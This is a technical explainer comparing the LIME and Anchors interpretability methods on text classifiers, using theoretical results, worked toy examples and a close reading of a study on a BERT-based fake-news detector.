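Anchors can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues reported a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation in 2018. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports timings on sentences from film reviews. An explanation took 32 seconds on average with a random forest as the classifier. With Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, it took 513 seconds on a server with four GPUs, and the average anchor had 4.34 words. The tests used a $\delta$ of 0.6, which is far looser than either value in the table. A BERT-style classifier has a small fraction of Llama's parameters, so each run takes much less computation.

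Running the classifier on perturbations takes most of the time. Yu and colleagues cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds by storing unfinished rules from earlier texts and adapting them to similar new texts. However, this lengthened the average anchor to 5.39 words, making the explanations slightly less general.

### What a complete search would return

To study the method mathematically, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the approximate search with an exhaustive one. It considers every possible rule and narrows the list in stages:

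1. Keep the rules with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. Of those, keep the shortest.
3. Of those, keep the ones with the highest precision.
4. If several are left, choose one at random.

The official software checks only some of the possible rules. It also skips the third step, so it may return a rule with a precision of 0.96 when an equally short one reaches 0.99.

How much this matters depends on the length of the text. Lopardo and colleagues compared the software's anchors with those of an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples, using five fairly simple classifiers, none of them a transformer. On restaurant reviews averaging 11 words, the average Jaccard similarity was between 0.87 and 1.00, depending on the classifier. On Yelp reviews averaging 133 words, it was still 1.00 for the two classifiers based on simple rules, but it dropped to between 0.68 and 0.75 for a logistic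 model, a perceptron (another linear classifier) and a random forest. The experiment took about half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than a day on the Yelp reviews, so the exhaustive version is too slow for practical use.

Lopardo and colleagues also proved that when the exhaustive search uses exact precisions, it never includes a word that the classifier ignores. Removing such a word shortens the rule without changing its precision, so the search always selects the shorter rule. This guarantee does not cover the software, which uses an approximate search. In one test, the researchers set a logistic model's coefficient for the word "indie" to zero and ran Anchors 100 times on the same text. "Indie" still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, so a word's presence in an anchor does not prove that the classifier uses it. They attribute this result to the approximate search,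 but note that the exhaustive version can make the same mistake when it uses estimated precisions.

Lopardo and colleagues also proved that small errors in the estimated precisions don't change the exhaustive search's answer if there is a clear winner. With a threshold of 0.95, the best rule needs a precision of at least 0.9875, its rivals of the same length must be at or below 0.9625, and every estimate must be within 0.0125 of the truth. By their formula, an 11-word review would need about 36,000 perturbations per candidate to make this 95% certain. That figure is a worst case, but the need for a clear winner is a real restriction, because when a classifier is very confident, many different rules keep the label and the software picks among them more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that the official implementation isn't designed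 to return the best anchor.

### Empty, very long and missing rules

Sometimes Anchors returns a rule with no words in it, which Seldon describes as expected behaviour in Alibi's FAQ. An empty rule means that at least 95% of perturbations keep the label even when no word is protected. It applies to every perturbation, so its coverage is 1.

At the other extreme, a rule may contain most of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from income data. The model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of his twelve recorded attributes. Almost any change would have flipped the prediction. They say such a rule shows little except that the case is close to the decision boundary, where the model switches labels. They add that a LIME explanation may be more useful there. Predictions of very rare classes can also have long anchors.

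A single made-up classifier can produce both extremes. Suppose a review contains ten positive words, and the classifier labels a text positive if at least $k$ of them are present. The ten words are equally important for every value of $k$, but the anchor changes greatly with $k$.

| Positive words required ($k$) | Length of the shortest anchor | Its precision | Equally good anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
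| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.97 | 252 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 10 |

When two words are enough, about 99% of perturbations keep at least two of the ten positive words by chance, so the anchor doesn't need to fix any of them. When nine are required, deleting any two of the ten changes the label, and the anchor needs nine words. An anchor's length therefore depends on how many words the text can lose before its label changes, and doesn't measure how many words the classifier uses. When $k=6$, there are also 252 equally good anchors, and a user who sees one of them can't tell that the other five positive words matter just as much.

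Seldon says an empty anchor means that no particular subset of the input is necessary for the prediction, which can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. For example, if a fake-news detector labels nearly every half-erased article "real", articles it labels "real" will tend to get empty anchors, while articles it labels "fake" will need enough protected words to overcome that default. A classifier can still depend on the text when the anchor is empty. With $k=2$, the classifier uses only the ten positive words, but there are many more of them than it needs. The same surplus can also keep a repeated word out of an anchor.

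The last puzzling outcome is that Anchors finds no valid rule. In theory this can't happen with text, because a rule containing every word leaves nothing to change, so its precision is 1 and it always qualifies. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to show that their search must eventually end. But such a rule just repeats the text, and users often set limits that stop the search before it gets that far. Alibi, for example, lets users limit the number of words in an anchor. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that the method may fail to find a suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict or the classifier's behaviour is too complex.

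When no rule meets the precision requirement, Alibi may still return the one with the widest coverage among those that failed. Seldon's documentation describes this behavior for data with numerical features. The highlighted words are not an anchor if the rule's precision is below the threshold, but they look the same either way, so it's worth checking the reported precision.

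## What happened when both methods explained the same BERT-based fake-news detector?

Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021), in *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, ran LIME and Anchors on the same BERT-based fake-news detector. For one headline, LIME returned large weights while Anchors found no rule. The study is five years old and prints only a handful of explanations, but it shows both outputs for the same headlines, so readers can check how well they agree.

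The researchers wanted an add-on that could explain an existing detector without retraining it, because a police officer who opens a case over a fake story can't justify it by pointing to a program's verdict. To their knowledge, nobody had used Anchors on this kind of detector before.

### The detector and the settings

The detector is built on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The researchers froze DistilBERT and trained only a few layers on top of it. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes the tokens in order while updating a running summary. A pooling layer then keeps the highest value that each of the LSTM's 50 outputs reaches anywhere in the text, and two final layers turn those values into probabilities for "fake" and "real".

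The detector uses only the titles of news articles, because the researchers wanted short texts like those on social media. They trained it on 80% of a set of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake titles, and it was 98% accurate on the rest. All the real titles came from the news agency Reuters, so a detector could score well by recognising Reuters' house style. The researchers didn't test this one on real news from other sources.

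The researchers ran LIME with 5,000 perturbations and displayed five words per title. For Anchors, they used the Alibi library with a precision threshold of 0.95 and kept three candidate rules per round. They also set the "temperature" and "top_n" options, which in Seldon's code for Alibi only affect replacement with similar words. These options probably had no effect here, because the researchers had Anchors replace words with "UNK". LIME deletes words instead, so the two methods gave the detector titles altered in different ways.

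### Four headlines

The researchers chose one headline for each possible outcome, listed in the table in this order: fake news the detector caught, real news it recognised, real news it called fake, and fake news it called real. Positive LIME weights count towards "fake" and negative ones towards "real", whatever the detector decided. The paper gives no overlap figures, so the last column is calculated from its word lists.

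| Headline | Probability of "fake" | LIME weights | Anchor and precision | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI NEW YORK FIELD OFFICE Just Gave A Wake Up Call To Hillary Clinton | 0.97 | Gave +0.28, Just +0.25, A +0.23, Hillary +0.21, Clinton +0.17 | not found | – |
| Turkey-backed rebels in Syria put IS jihadists through rehab | 0.00 | Turkey −0.02, Syria −0.02, in −0.01, backed −0.01, jihadists −0.01 | rehab, Turkey, through (1.00) | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
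| Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches | 0.58 | and +0.17, Obama +0.16, Haley +0.13, looms −0.05, behind +0.05 | and, Obama (0.96) | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Pope Francis Demands Christians Apologize For Marginalizing LGBT People | 0.29 | For −0.10, Pope −0.08, People +0.08, Marginalizing +0.08, LGBT +0.04 | Pope, Francis, Demands, Christians, Apologize, For, a blank space (1.00) | 2/10 = 0.20 |

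The LIME and Anchors explanations of the Turkey headline share only the word "Turkey". Szczepański and colleagues call this overlap a strong indicator that the word is important, and suggest that "rehab" and "through" may be by-products of the search. But one shared word is no evidence of agreement, because the title has only ten words. Two random selections from it, one of five words and one of three, would have at least one word in common 92% of the time, and 1.5 words on average.

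LIME's weight for "Turkey" is also tiny. Removing the word changes the probability by about 0.02, and subtracting all five weights would raise the probability of "fake" to only about 0.07. The detector's prediction for this title seems so confident that no single word matters much. A word that both methods highlight can still have little effect on the prediction.

Even if the two explanations shared more words, the overlap would be weak evidence that they are correct, because the methods aren't independent. Both run the same detector on altered titles, so if it reacts oddly to those titles, both explanations can reflect the same odd behavior.

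For the Obama headline, the anchor consists of exactly the two words with the largest LIME weights, "and" and "Obama". A random pair of words from this eight-word title would have a 1 in 28 chance of matching LIME's top two. The Jaccard similarity is just 0.4, but only because LIME's list is longer than the anchor.

This is the closest agreement in the study, but the researchers' explanation of it leaves out the word "and". They attribute the label to the names "Obama" and "Haley", and suggest that the detector learned to associate these people with fake news. The word "and" has the largest LIME weight and also appears in the anchor, so by their own standard it is at least as important as "Obama". Famous names make a more plausible explanation than "and", but not necessarily a more faithful one. Headline writers often use a comma in place of "and", so the word could be a sign of house style,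 though nobody has tested this.

The two outputs are hardest to reconcile on the word "Haley". Subtracting its LIME weight lowers the probability of "fake" from 0.58 to 0.45, which would change the label. The anchor doesn't include "Haley", so about half of the perturbations used to estimate its precision lack the name. Only 4% of all the perturbations changed the label, so even if every one of those lacked "Haley", the detector still classified about 92% of the titles without the name as fake. Perhaps the name matters less while "and" and "Obama" are both present, or perhaps replacing it with "UNK" has a different effect from deleting it.

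Szczepański and colleagues also read the precision of 0.96 as a guarantee of at least 0.96, but it's only the share observed in a sample. Seldon's search code accepts a rule whose lower bound is only just above 0.90, so the true precision could be somewhat below 0.96.

For the Pope headline, the anchor contains every word except "Marginalizing", "LGBT" and "People". The researchers conclude that these three words seem to have no impact on the outcome. LIME, however, gives them weights of +0.08, +0.04 and +0.08, about as large as the weights it gives "For" and "Pope" in the other direction.

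The two outputs are consistent given the signs of LIME's weights. The detector labelled this title "real", and the three words missing from the anchor are exactly the ones that LIME counts towards "fake". A rule for keeping the label "real" doesn't need words that make "fake" more likely. Subtracting their weights lowers the probability of "fake" from 0.29 to 0.09, a large change, but the label stays "real". Because Anchors uses only the label, a word outside the anchor can still change the probability.

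If the three words left out were chosen at random, the chance of getting these three would be 1 in 84. That's suggestive, but it is a pattern noticed afterwards in a single headline. The Jaccard similarity of 0.20 does not show this pattern.

The precision of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because only three words are free to change, which allows just eight possible perturbations, including the original title. The rule covers so much of the text that it shows little more than that the detector classifies this title as real even when up to three words change.

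The blank space in the anchor probably comes from Alibi, which splits the text with spaCy, a language-processing library, and treats every resulting token as a word it can keep or replace. An extra space in the title can become its own token. BERT's tokenizer ignores extra spaces, so the blank can't have affected the detector directly. But replacing the blank with "UNK" adds a word to the title. Anchors may have kept the blank because that prevented "UNK" from appearing there, or the search may have added the blank to the anchor by chance.

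### Why was there no anchor for the Clinton headline?

All five of LIME's words for the Clinton headline point towards "fake", and the researchers highlight the phrase "Just Gave A" as well as the name. The weights add up to 1.14. Subtracting that from 0.97 gives −0.17, which isn't a possible probability, so a weighted sum can't describe the detector accurately across all these deletions. Still, the large weights suggest that deleting words from this title often pushed the detector towards "real".

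Anchors found no rule, and Szczepański and colleagues report that this was very common for titles classified as fake. They don't explain why. The label may have been so stable that no particular word had to be kept to preserve it, or so fragile that no acceptable rule could keep it from changing.

Seldon's code makes the stable case more likely. Before the search starts, the software tests a rule with no words. If that rule passes, the software returns an empty list of words and an empty precision field, which looks very much like the blank entry in the paper's table. With Alibi's default settings, this happens when the label stays the same in at least 99 of the first 100 perturbations. If the search fails, the software instead issues a warning and returns the best rule it found and its precision. An older version of the code, reproduced in Snyk's *alibi.explainers.anchor base.AnchorBaseBeam*,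 has the same fallback.

The researchers may have discarded a rule that failed, but a search on text can fail only if a limit stops it early, and they don't mention one. The Pope anchor has seven items, so any limit on length can't have been very strict.

If the rule was empty, the detector kept classifying the Clinton title as fake with about half its words replaced by "UNK". One explanation is that the detector classifies any title full of "UNK" as fake, whatever its other words are, because such a title looks nothing like a Reuters headline. Titles classified as fake would then keep their label with no words held fixed, while titles classified as real would need some words held fixed to keep theirs.

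The Turkey headline fits this explanation. LIME's tiny weights suggest that deleting words hardly ever changed its label to "fake", yet Anchors needed three words to keep the label "real" when other words were replaced with "UNK". The anchor lengths fit too. The Obama headline has a much shorter anchor than the Pope headline, as one would expect if "UNK" pushes titles towards "fake", because the Obama headline was already classified as fake. Closeness to the decision boundary can't explain the difference, since the Obama headline is closer to it than the Pope headline.

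This explanation remains untested, but it could be checked by giving the detector titles made up entirely of "UNK" and seeing how it labels them. An imbalanced dataset is an unlikely cause, because 52% of the titles were fake and 48% were real.

### The same experiment on a second detector

Szczepański and colleagues repeated the exercise with a detector that doesn't use BERT, a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each title both forwards and backwards. It was 92% accurate on a different collection of 18,285 titles, 57% of them real. Because both the data and the architecture changed, comparing the two detectors can't show which change caused any difference in the explanations.

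The overlap was low again. For a correctly detected fake title about Wikileaks, LIME's list and the anchor shared only "Presstitutes", a mocking word for journalists, giving a similarity of 1/6. For a real title about the actress Alyssa Milano that the detector misclassified as fake, they shared only "Milano" (1/7). For a fake title about Bill Clinton that it misclassified as real, the anchor was the single word "Role", and the similarity was 1/5.

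The Bill Clinton title shows how a word with a large LIME weight can be missing from an anchor. LIME gave its largest weight, −0.48, to "Securing" and its second largest, −0.42, to "Role". Yet "Role" alone had a precision of 1.00, so the detector called the title real whether or not "Securing" was there. This would happen if either word were enough for the label "real", because LIME would give weight to both while an anchor would need only one.

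Anchors found no rule for "Senate Formally Takes Up Gorsuch Nomination, and Braces for Turmoil - The New York Times", which the detector correctly called real. The researchers note that three of the five words in LIME's explanation are names, with a combined weight of 0.32 towards "real". Two of them, "York" and "Times", come from the newspaper's name at the end of the title. The detector may have learned that titles naming *The New York Times* are real, and LIME is useful here because it exposes that possible shortcut.

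For this detector, the title missing an anchor is classified as real. The number of items in each anchor shows how the pattern changes.

| Detector | Titles classified as fake | Titles classified as real |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT with an LSTM on top | none found, 2 | 3, 7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 2, 3 | none found, 1 |

If "none found" means an empty rule, the rules were shorter for fake titles with one detector and for real titles with the other. That would make sense if one detector tended to label heavily damaged titles "fake" and the other tended to label them "real". But the evidence is thin. If the four lengths in a row were assigned to the labels at random, they would split this cleanly a third of the time, and both rows would do so one time in nine.

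The anchor for the Milano title was "Milano", "Women" and "Up", and "Up" may be there because of "UNK". The researchers removed stop words (very common words such as "to" and "the") before the text reached this detector, using tools that include the NLTK library. NLTK's standard English list contains "up". If they used that list and cleaned the perturbations in the same way, the detector never received "up". Deleting the word would then leave the detector's input unchanged, but replacing it with "UNK" would add a new word.

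LIME's results fit this account. None of the 20 words it listed for the second detector is a stop word, as expected if deleting a stop word has no effect. The same title also weakens the researchers' view that names had a high impact on the classification. LIME gave "Milano" a weight of +0.07 towards "fake", but it gave "Trump" and "Alyssa" weights of −0.04 and −0.03 towards "real".

### How much four headlines can establish

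The paper shows explanations for four of the 8,980 titles in the BERT-based detector's test set. The researchers picked these themselves and don't describe a selection rule. The detector misclassified two of the four, although at 98% accuracy it would misclassify only about 180 titles in the whole set.

The hand-picked examples show that LIME and Anchors can choose almost entirely different words for a BERT-based detector or agree on the most important ones, and that LIME can return large weights where Anchors returns nothing. They don't show how often each outcome occurs or how much the chosen words overlap on average. To measure that, the researchers would have had to run both methods on a few hundred randomly chosen titles. They also report no repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

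The study also doesn't test whether either explanation is faithful. The researchers could have deleted "and" from the Obama headline, run the detector again and compared the new probability with the 0.41 that LIME's weight implies. They don't report how well LIME's surrogate fits the detector or the anchors' coverage. With coin-flip perturbations, the Pope anchor's coverage is only 0.008.

Szczepański and colleagues draw fairly cautious conclusions: the methods can explain such detectors "to a degree", different methods tend to highlight different patterns, and Anchors doesn't always find an explanation. They reasonably recommend using more than one method, but they don't say what an operator should do when the explanations differ. In their own examples, they sometimes treat the shared words as meaningful and play down the others, which makes the explanations look more consistent than they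 are.

*Machine and deep learning algorithms for sentiment analysis during COVID-19* credits Szczepański and colleagues with showing that explainability increases users' trust. They argue that operators would benefit from explanations, but they didn't test this on any users.

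## Why do the two methods differ even when the model is fully known?

LIME and Anchors can highlight different words even when a classifier fits in one line and anyone can see which words it uses. With the fake-news detector, nobody can check the explanations against the truth, because nobody knows how DistilBERT uses "and" or "Haley".

The two methods differ mainly because they measure different things. A LIME weight estimates a word's average effect on the output. Anchors searches for a sufficient set of words, meaning that keeping those words is enough to preserve the label with high probability.

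### One formula for both

The examples below simplify LIME so the arithmetic can be done by hand. Like Anchors, the simplified version perturbs text by keeping each word independently with probability 1/2. All perturbations count equally, and the classifier outputs 1 for positive and 0 for negative. LIME's own sampling and proximity weights are different, so the weights it actually assigns to words will also differ from those in the examples.

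Under these assumptions, the linear model's weight for word $j$ is

$$w_j = P(f=1\mid j\text{ kept}) - P(f=1\mid j\text{ removed})$$

For a text labelled positive, the first term is the precision of a rule containing only word $j$. The second is how often the label stays positive without that word. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) interpret LIME similarly in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, as the difference in sufficiency between a feature's actual value and the alternative. They link anchors to sufficiency alone.

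The average of the two terms is the share of all perturbations that get the positive label, which is also the precision of the empty rule. The weight can therefore be rewritten as

$$w_j = 2\,\bigl[\operatorname{prec}(\{j\})-\operatorname{prec}(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

In this setting, LIME therefore ranks words in the same order as their precision as one-word rules. Anchors begins by comparing one-word rules, so if it needs any words, it should start with LIME's top word. The outputs can differ only after that first word, because Anchors stops once it has enough words and evaluates each additional word together with those already chosen.

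### "(not and bad) or good"

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". The review being explained contains each of these three words once. No other words affect the label, so there are eight cases, depending on which of the three words are kept.

| Words kept | Classifier | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.25 |
| "bad" | 0 | 0.25 |
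| "not", "bad" | 1 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "not", "good" | 1 | 1.00 |
| "bad", "good" | 1 | 1.00 |
| all three | 1 | 1.25 |

All four cases with "good" are positive, and one of the four without it is positive, so the weight of "good" is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Three of the four cases with "not" are positive, and two of the four without it are, so the weight of "not" is 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4. The weight of "bad" is also 1/4, by the same calculation, and the intercept is 0.

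The anchor is "good" alone, which has a precision of 1. "Not" and "bad" each have a precision of 3/4, and together they also reach 1, but that rule is longer. Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search always returns "good" for a classifier of this form, whatever the precision threshold.

Lopardo and Garreau ran the real software on this classifier and on a simpler one that only checks for "good". Anchors gave the same explanation for both, while LIME's weights differed. Lopardo and Garreau had expected both methods to highlight all three words, since all three seem important for the decision.

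The anchor correctly shows that "good" is enough for a positive label, but it leaves out too much for someone who reads it as the reason for the label. That reader would expect the label to turn negative without "good", but the review stays positive because "not" and "bad" are still there. LIME's weights show that those two words matter, but not that they make the review positive only when both are present.

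### Five words, all or any

Suppose a review contains each of five particular words once. One classifier labels a text positive only if all five words are present, and another labels it positive if at least one is.

For the "all" classifier, a perturbation that keeps a given word is classified as positive only if it also keeps the other four, which has a probability of 1/16. A perturbation that drops the word is never positive, so the word's weight is 1/16 − 0 = 1/16. For the "any" classifier, a perturbation that keeps the word is always positive, and one that drops it has a 15/16 probability of being positive, because it needs to keep only one of the other four. The weight is 1 − 15/16 = 1/16, the same as for the "all" classifier.

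| | All five required | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each word | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Intercept | −1/8 | 13/16 |
| Precision of a one-word rule | 1/16 | 1 |
| Precision of the empty rule | 1/32 | 31/32 |
| Deleting one word from the original | label changes | label stays |
| Shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95 | all five words | no words |

The two surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which few readers look at. Both have an $R^2$ of 5/31, or about 0.16. This low value indicates that a weighted sum describes these classifiers badly, but since it is the same for both, it doesn't show how they differ.

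Anchors clearly distinguishes the two classifiers. The "all" classifier needs a five-word anchor, because a rule with only four of the words has a precision of 1/2. For the "any" classifier, the empty rule has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97. The exhaustive version that Lopardo and colleagues study doesn't allow empty rules, so it would return one of the five words at random. It would omit the other four, whereas LIME would list all five.

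The exact tie between the weights depends on the simplification. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, in a long text at LIME's default bandwidth, each word gets a weight of about 0.24 for the "all" classifier and 0.05 for the "any" classifier. The weights differ because this bandwidth makes copies with few deletions count for more, and losing one or two words matters only to the "all" classifier. With a very wide bandwidth, the weights are tied again at 1/7. Even at the default, a reader who sees five weights of 0.05 can't tell whether the words are substitutes for one another or weak influences that add up.

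### Why repeating a word can remove it from the anchor

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and each word appears once in the review. The rule "good" then has a precision of only 1/2, so the anchor needs both words.

If "very" appears $m$ times, Anchors flips a separate coin for each occurrence. A perturbation that keeps "good" is negative only if it loses every "very", so

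$$\operatorname{prec}(\{\text{good}\})=1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^m$$

With four occurrences of "very", the anchor "good" has a precision of 0.9375, just short of the default threshold of 0.95. With five, its precision is about 0.969, so "good" passes alone and "very" is left out of the anchor. Lopardo and Garreau observed this with the review "Food is very very very very good!" and the same sentence with one more "very". Over 100 runs with the second review, "very" disappeared from most of the anchors.

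For a threshold $\tau$, the word drops out once

$$m\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

| Precision threshold | Occurrences needed for "very" to drop out |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 10 |

When a classifier requires several words, the precision is the product of one such factor for each required word the rule leaves out. If "really" is also required, and both "really" and "very" appear five times, leaving out both gives 0.969², or about 0.94, so the rule can leave out only one of them. If one of them appears a sixth time, the product rises to 0.954, and the rule can leave out both.

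The breakpoint is lower when a text can receive the label in a second way. Lopardo and Garreau also tested a classifier that accepts texts containing either both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good". When a perturbation removes every "very", the text still keeps its label if "not" and "bad" both remain, which happens a quarter of the time. With m occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" is therefore 1 − ¾ · (½)^m, which reaches 0.953 with only four occurrences. LIME gives all four words the same weight however often "very" appears.

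Lopardo and Garreau call this effect surprising and undesirable, especially since, they say, the user doesn't control the breakpoint. The user can in fact move it by changing the precision threshold, but hardly anyone choosing 0.95 over 0.90 would realise that this also changes how many repetitions make a word disappear from the explanation.

The anchor is correct for perturbations of this one review, but it can fail on other reviews, where anchors are also meant to apply. "Food is good!" contains the anchor "good", yet this classifier labels it negative. The precision of 0.969 doesn't rule out such errors, because Anchors measured it on perturbed copies of a review in which "very" appeared many times.

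This difference comes mainly from how the methods delete repeated words, and has little to do with average effect and sufficiency. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, while Anchors deletes each one separately. If Anchors deleted them together, "good" would have a precision of 1/2 and the anchor would keep "very". LIME has an option, meant for classifiers that depend on word order, such as BERT, that treats each occurrence separately. With that option, "good" would get a weight of 31/32 and each of the five "very"s only 1/32, so a reader of LIME's list would probably overlook "very" too.

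The effect is probably rare in short texts. In Lopardo and colleagues' data, a word rarely appears more than three times in a restaurant review, but some words appear more than ten times in the longer Yelp reviews. The effect also depends on the classifier, because the calculation assumes one that only checks whether a word is present. In a linear classifier that counts occurrences, each additional "very" adds to the score. The exhaustive version of Anchors then picks words by their effect per occurrence, so repeating a word doesn't lower its rank.

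### Testing both methods on logistic models

Lopardo and Garreau's comparison is a short paper from a 2022 workshop on explainable and ethical AI. They used three review datasets (Restaurants, Yelp and IMDB) and explained only positive predictions. All their classifiers use TF-IDF scores and ignore word order. They describe LIME as using about 1,000 perturbations, fewer than the package's default of 5,000. For individual reviews, they ran each method 100 times and reported LIME's average weights and how often each anchor appeared.

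Besides the if-then rules above, they tested logistic models, which add up a score for each word, turn the total into a probability and predict "positive" if that probability exceeds 1/2. In one model, "good" had a coefficient of +5, "love" had −1 and every other word had 0. LIME gave non-zero weights only to "good" and "love", while Anchors returned only "good". In another model, "good" had a coefficient of 10 and the other words had small random ones. LIME gave "good" a large weight and the others small ones, and Anchors again returned only "good".

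Lopardo and Garreau regard both results as correct, but conclude that LIME captures more information even when the methods agree on the most important word. Part of the extra information comes from LIME's use of probabilities. If the first model has an intercept of zero, "love" lowers the probability but can't change the label in any perturbation that keeps "good", unless the TF-IDF score of "love" is more than five times that of "good". Anchors uses only labels, so it can't detect that influence.

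They then ran a larger test. In a logistic model, the contribution of word $j$ to the score of a document $z$ is $\lambda_j\phi(z)_j$, its coefficient times its TF-IDF score, so the words have a known ranking. Lopardo and Garreau define the ℓ-index of an explainer $E$ as

$$\ell_E=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal C}J\bigl(E_N(z),\Lambda_N(z)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of test documents, $\Lambda_N(z)$ contains the $N$ words with the largest contributions, $E_N(z)$ contains the explainer's top $N$ words, and $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. For each document, $N$ is the length of the anchor. A score of 1 means that the two sets of words are identical for every document.

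| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ℓ-index | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.23 |
| Anchors, ℓ-index | 0.67 ± 0.44 | 0.29 ± 0.43 | 0.22 ± 0.35 |
| LIME, seconds | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.73 ± 0.44 |
| Anchors, seconds | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 3.83 ± 13.95 | 33.87 ± 165.08 |

LIME finds the top words almost every time. Anchors does fairly well on the short restaurant reviews and badly on the other two collections. It's as fast as LIME on Restaurants, but about 46 times slower on IMDB. The spread of 165 seconds around an average of 34 means that some reviews took far longer than the rest.

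The spreads of the ℓ-index are close to what they would be if every document scored either 0 or 1. For example, all-or-nothing scores averaging 0.95 would have a spread of 0.22, exactly LIME's figure on Yelp. A single-word anchor produces such scores because it either is the top word or isn't. Lopardo and Garreau don't report the lengths of the anchors, but many probably had only one word. They also don't say how they scored empty anchors, for which the Jaccard similarity is 0/0.

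### Is a low ℓ-index a failure of Anchors?

The ℓ-index favors methods that rank words by their contribution, and only LIME is designed to do that. For a linear model, LIME's weights are roughly proportional to those contributions, as Mardaoui and Garreau had already shown. LIME's ℓ-index values of around 0.95 confirm that the theory holds in practice, with a limited number of perturbations and with probabilities instead of raw scores. But any method that estimates contributions would have an advantage in this test. Lopardo and Garreau note that an anchor doesn't have to consist of the most important words.

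This objection explains only part of the result, because sufficiency also favours the top words when the classifier is linear. Using an approximation to the precision and a condition on the intercept, Lopardo and colleagues proved that exhaustive Anchors adds words in order of $\lambda_j v_j$ until the rule passes. Here $v_j$ is the word's inverse document frequency, the part of TF-IDF that measures how rare it is. This ranking differs from the one in the ℓ-index only in ignoring how often a word appears. An ideal anchor should therefore score well, so there must be another reason for the score of 0.29.

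The researchers' own experiment suggests one reason for the difference. They ran Anchors ten times per document on logistic models and compared each anchor with the words that had the highest $\lambda_jv_j$. They then repeated the comparison on the reviews where the model was less confident.

| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled positive | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
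| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

On Yelp, the average similarity more than doubles when confident predictions are excluded. When a prediction is confident, many rules are valid, and the software picks among them almost at random. Less confident predictions have fewer valid rules, and those rules tend to contain the top words. Part of the increase may come from anchor length alone, since less confident predictions need longer anchors, and two longer lists drawn from the same short review share more words by chance. That can't explain much of the increase on Yelp, where reviews are much longer.

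Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern with small neural networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, which also use TF-IDF scores and ignore word order. They ranked words by the output's sensitivity to each word's score, multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency. The average similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on all positive reviews. For the three-layer network on Yelp, it rose from 0.50 to 0.88 when they kept only predictions with a probability below 0.85.

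A low ℓ-index doesn't show that the anchors were wrong. A one-word anchor can have a precision of 0.97 and still score 0 because the classifier ranks some other word higher. But the low score shows that readers shouldn't treat the words in an anchor as the most important ones, particularly when the classifier is confident. This is a limitation of anchors because highlighting words encourages readers to do so.

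### Necessity and sufficiency as separate measures

A natural response is to measure sufficiency and necessity separately and report both. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define them for any condition $c$ on a text, such as "contains 'good'", and any label $y$:

$$PS(c,y)=P(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1)$$

$$PN(c,y)=P(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y)$$

The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the share of texts that get the label among those that meet the condition. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the share of texts that meet the condition among those that get the label. Both depend on a distribution of texts that the user must choose. $PS$ equals an anchor's precision when that distribution comes from the perturbations Anchors uses, but nothing in an anchor's output corresponds to $PN$.

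In the example with "(not and bad) or good", five of the eight cases are positive, and four of those contain "good". The condition "contains 'good'" therefore has a $PS$ of 1 and a $PN$ of 0.8. Its $PN$ is below 1 because the fifth case is positive for another reason, which is that it contains both "not" and "bad". The condition that a text contains both of those words also has a $PS$ of 1, with a $PN$ of 0.4.

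Watson and colleagues' method, LENS, lists every minimal sufficient set instead of stopping at one, and reports how much of the label the whole list accounts for. In this example, it would list "good" and the pair "not" and "bad", with a combined $PN$ of 1. With a strict enough threshold, it would also distinguish the two five-word classifiers, listing one set of five words for "all" and five sets of one word for "any". LENS gives a fuller answer than LIME or Anchors, but it requires checking every subset of words. Their sentiment experiment included only sentences of ten words or fewer.

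They also ran, in effect, the ℓ-index test in reverse. SHAP is a relative of LIME that scores features with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For each $k$ from 1 to 9, they compared the sufficiency of SHAP's top $k$ features with that of the best set of $k$ features found by LENS. On credit data and spam emails, the LENS sets were more sufficient at every size. This test has the same weakness as the ℓ-index, because it measures sufficiency, which is what LENS searches for. Together, the two tests mainly show that methods do well on the quantity they were built to find.

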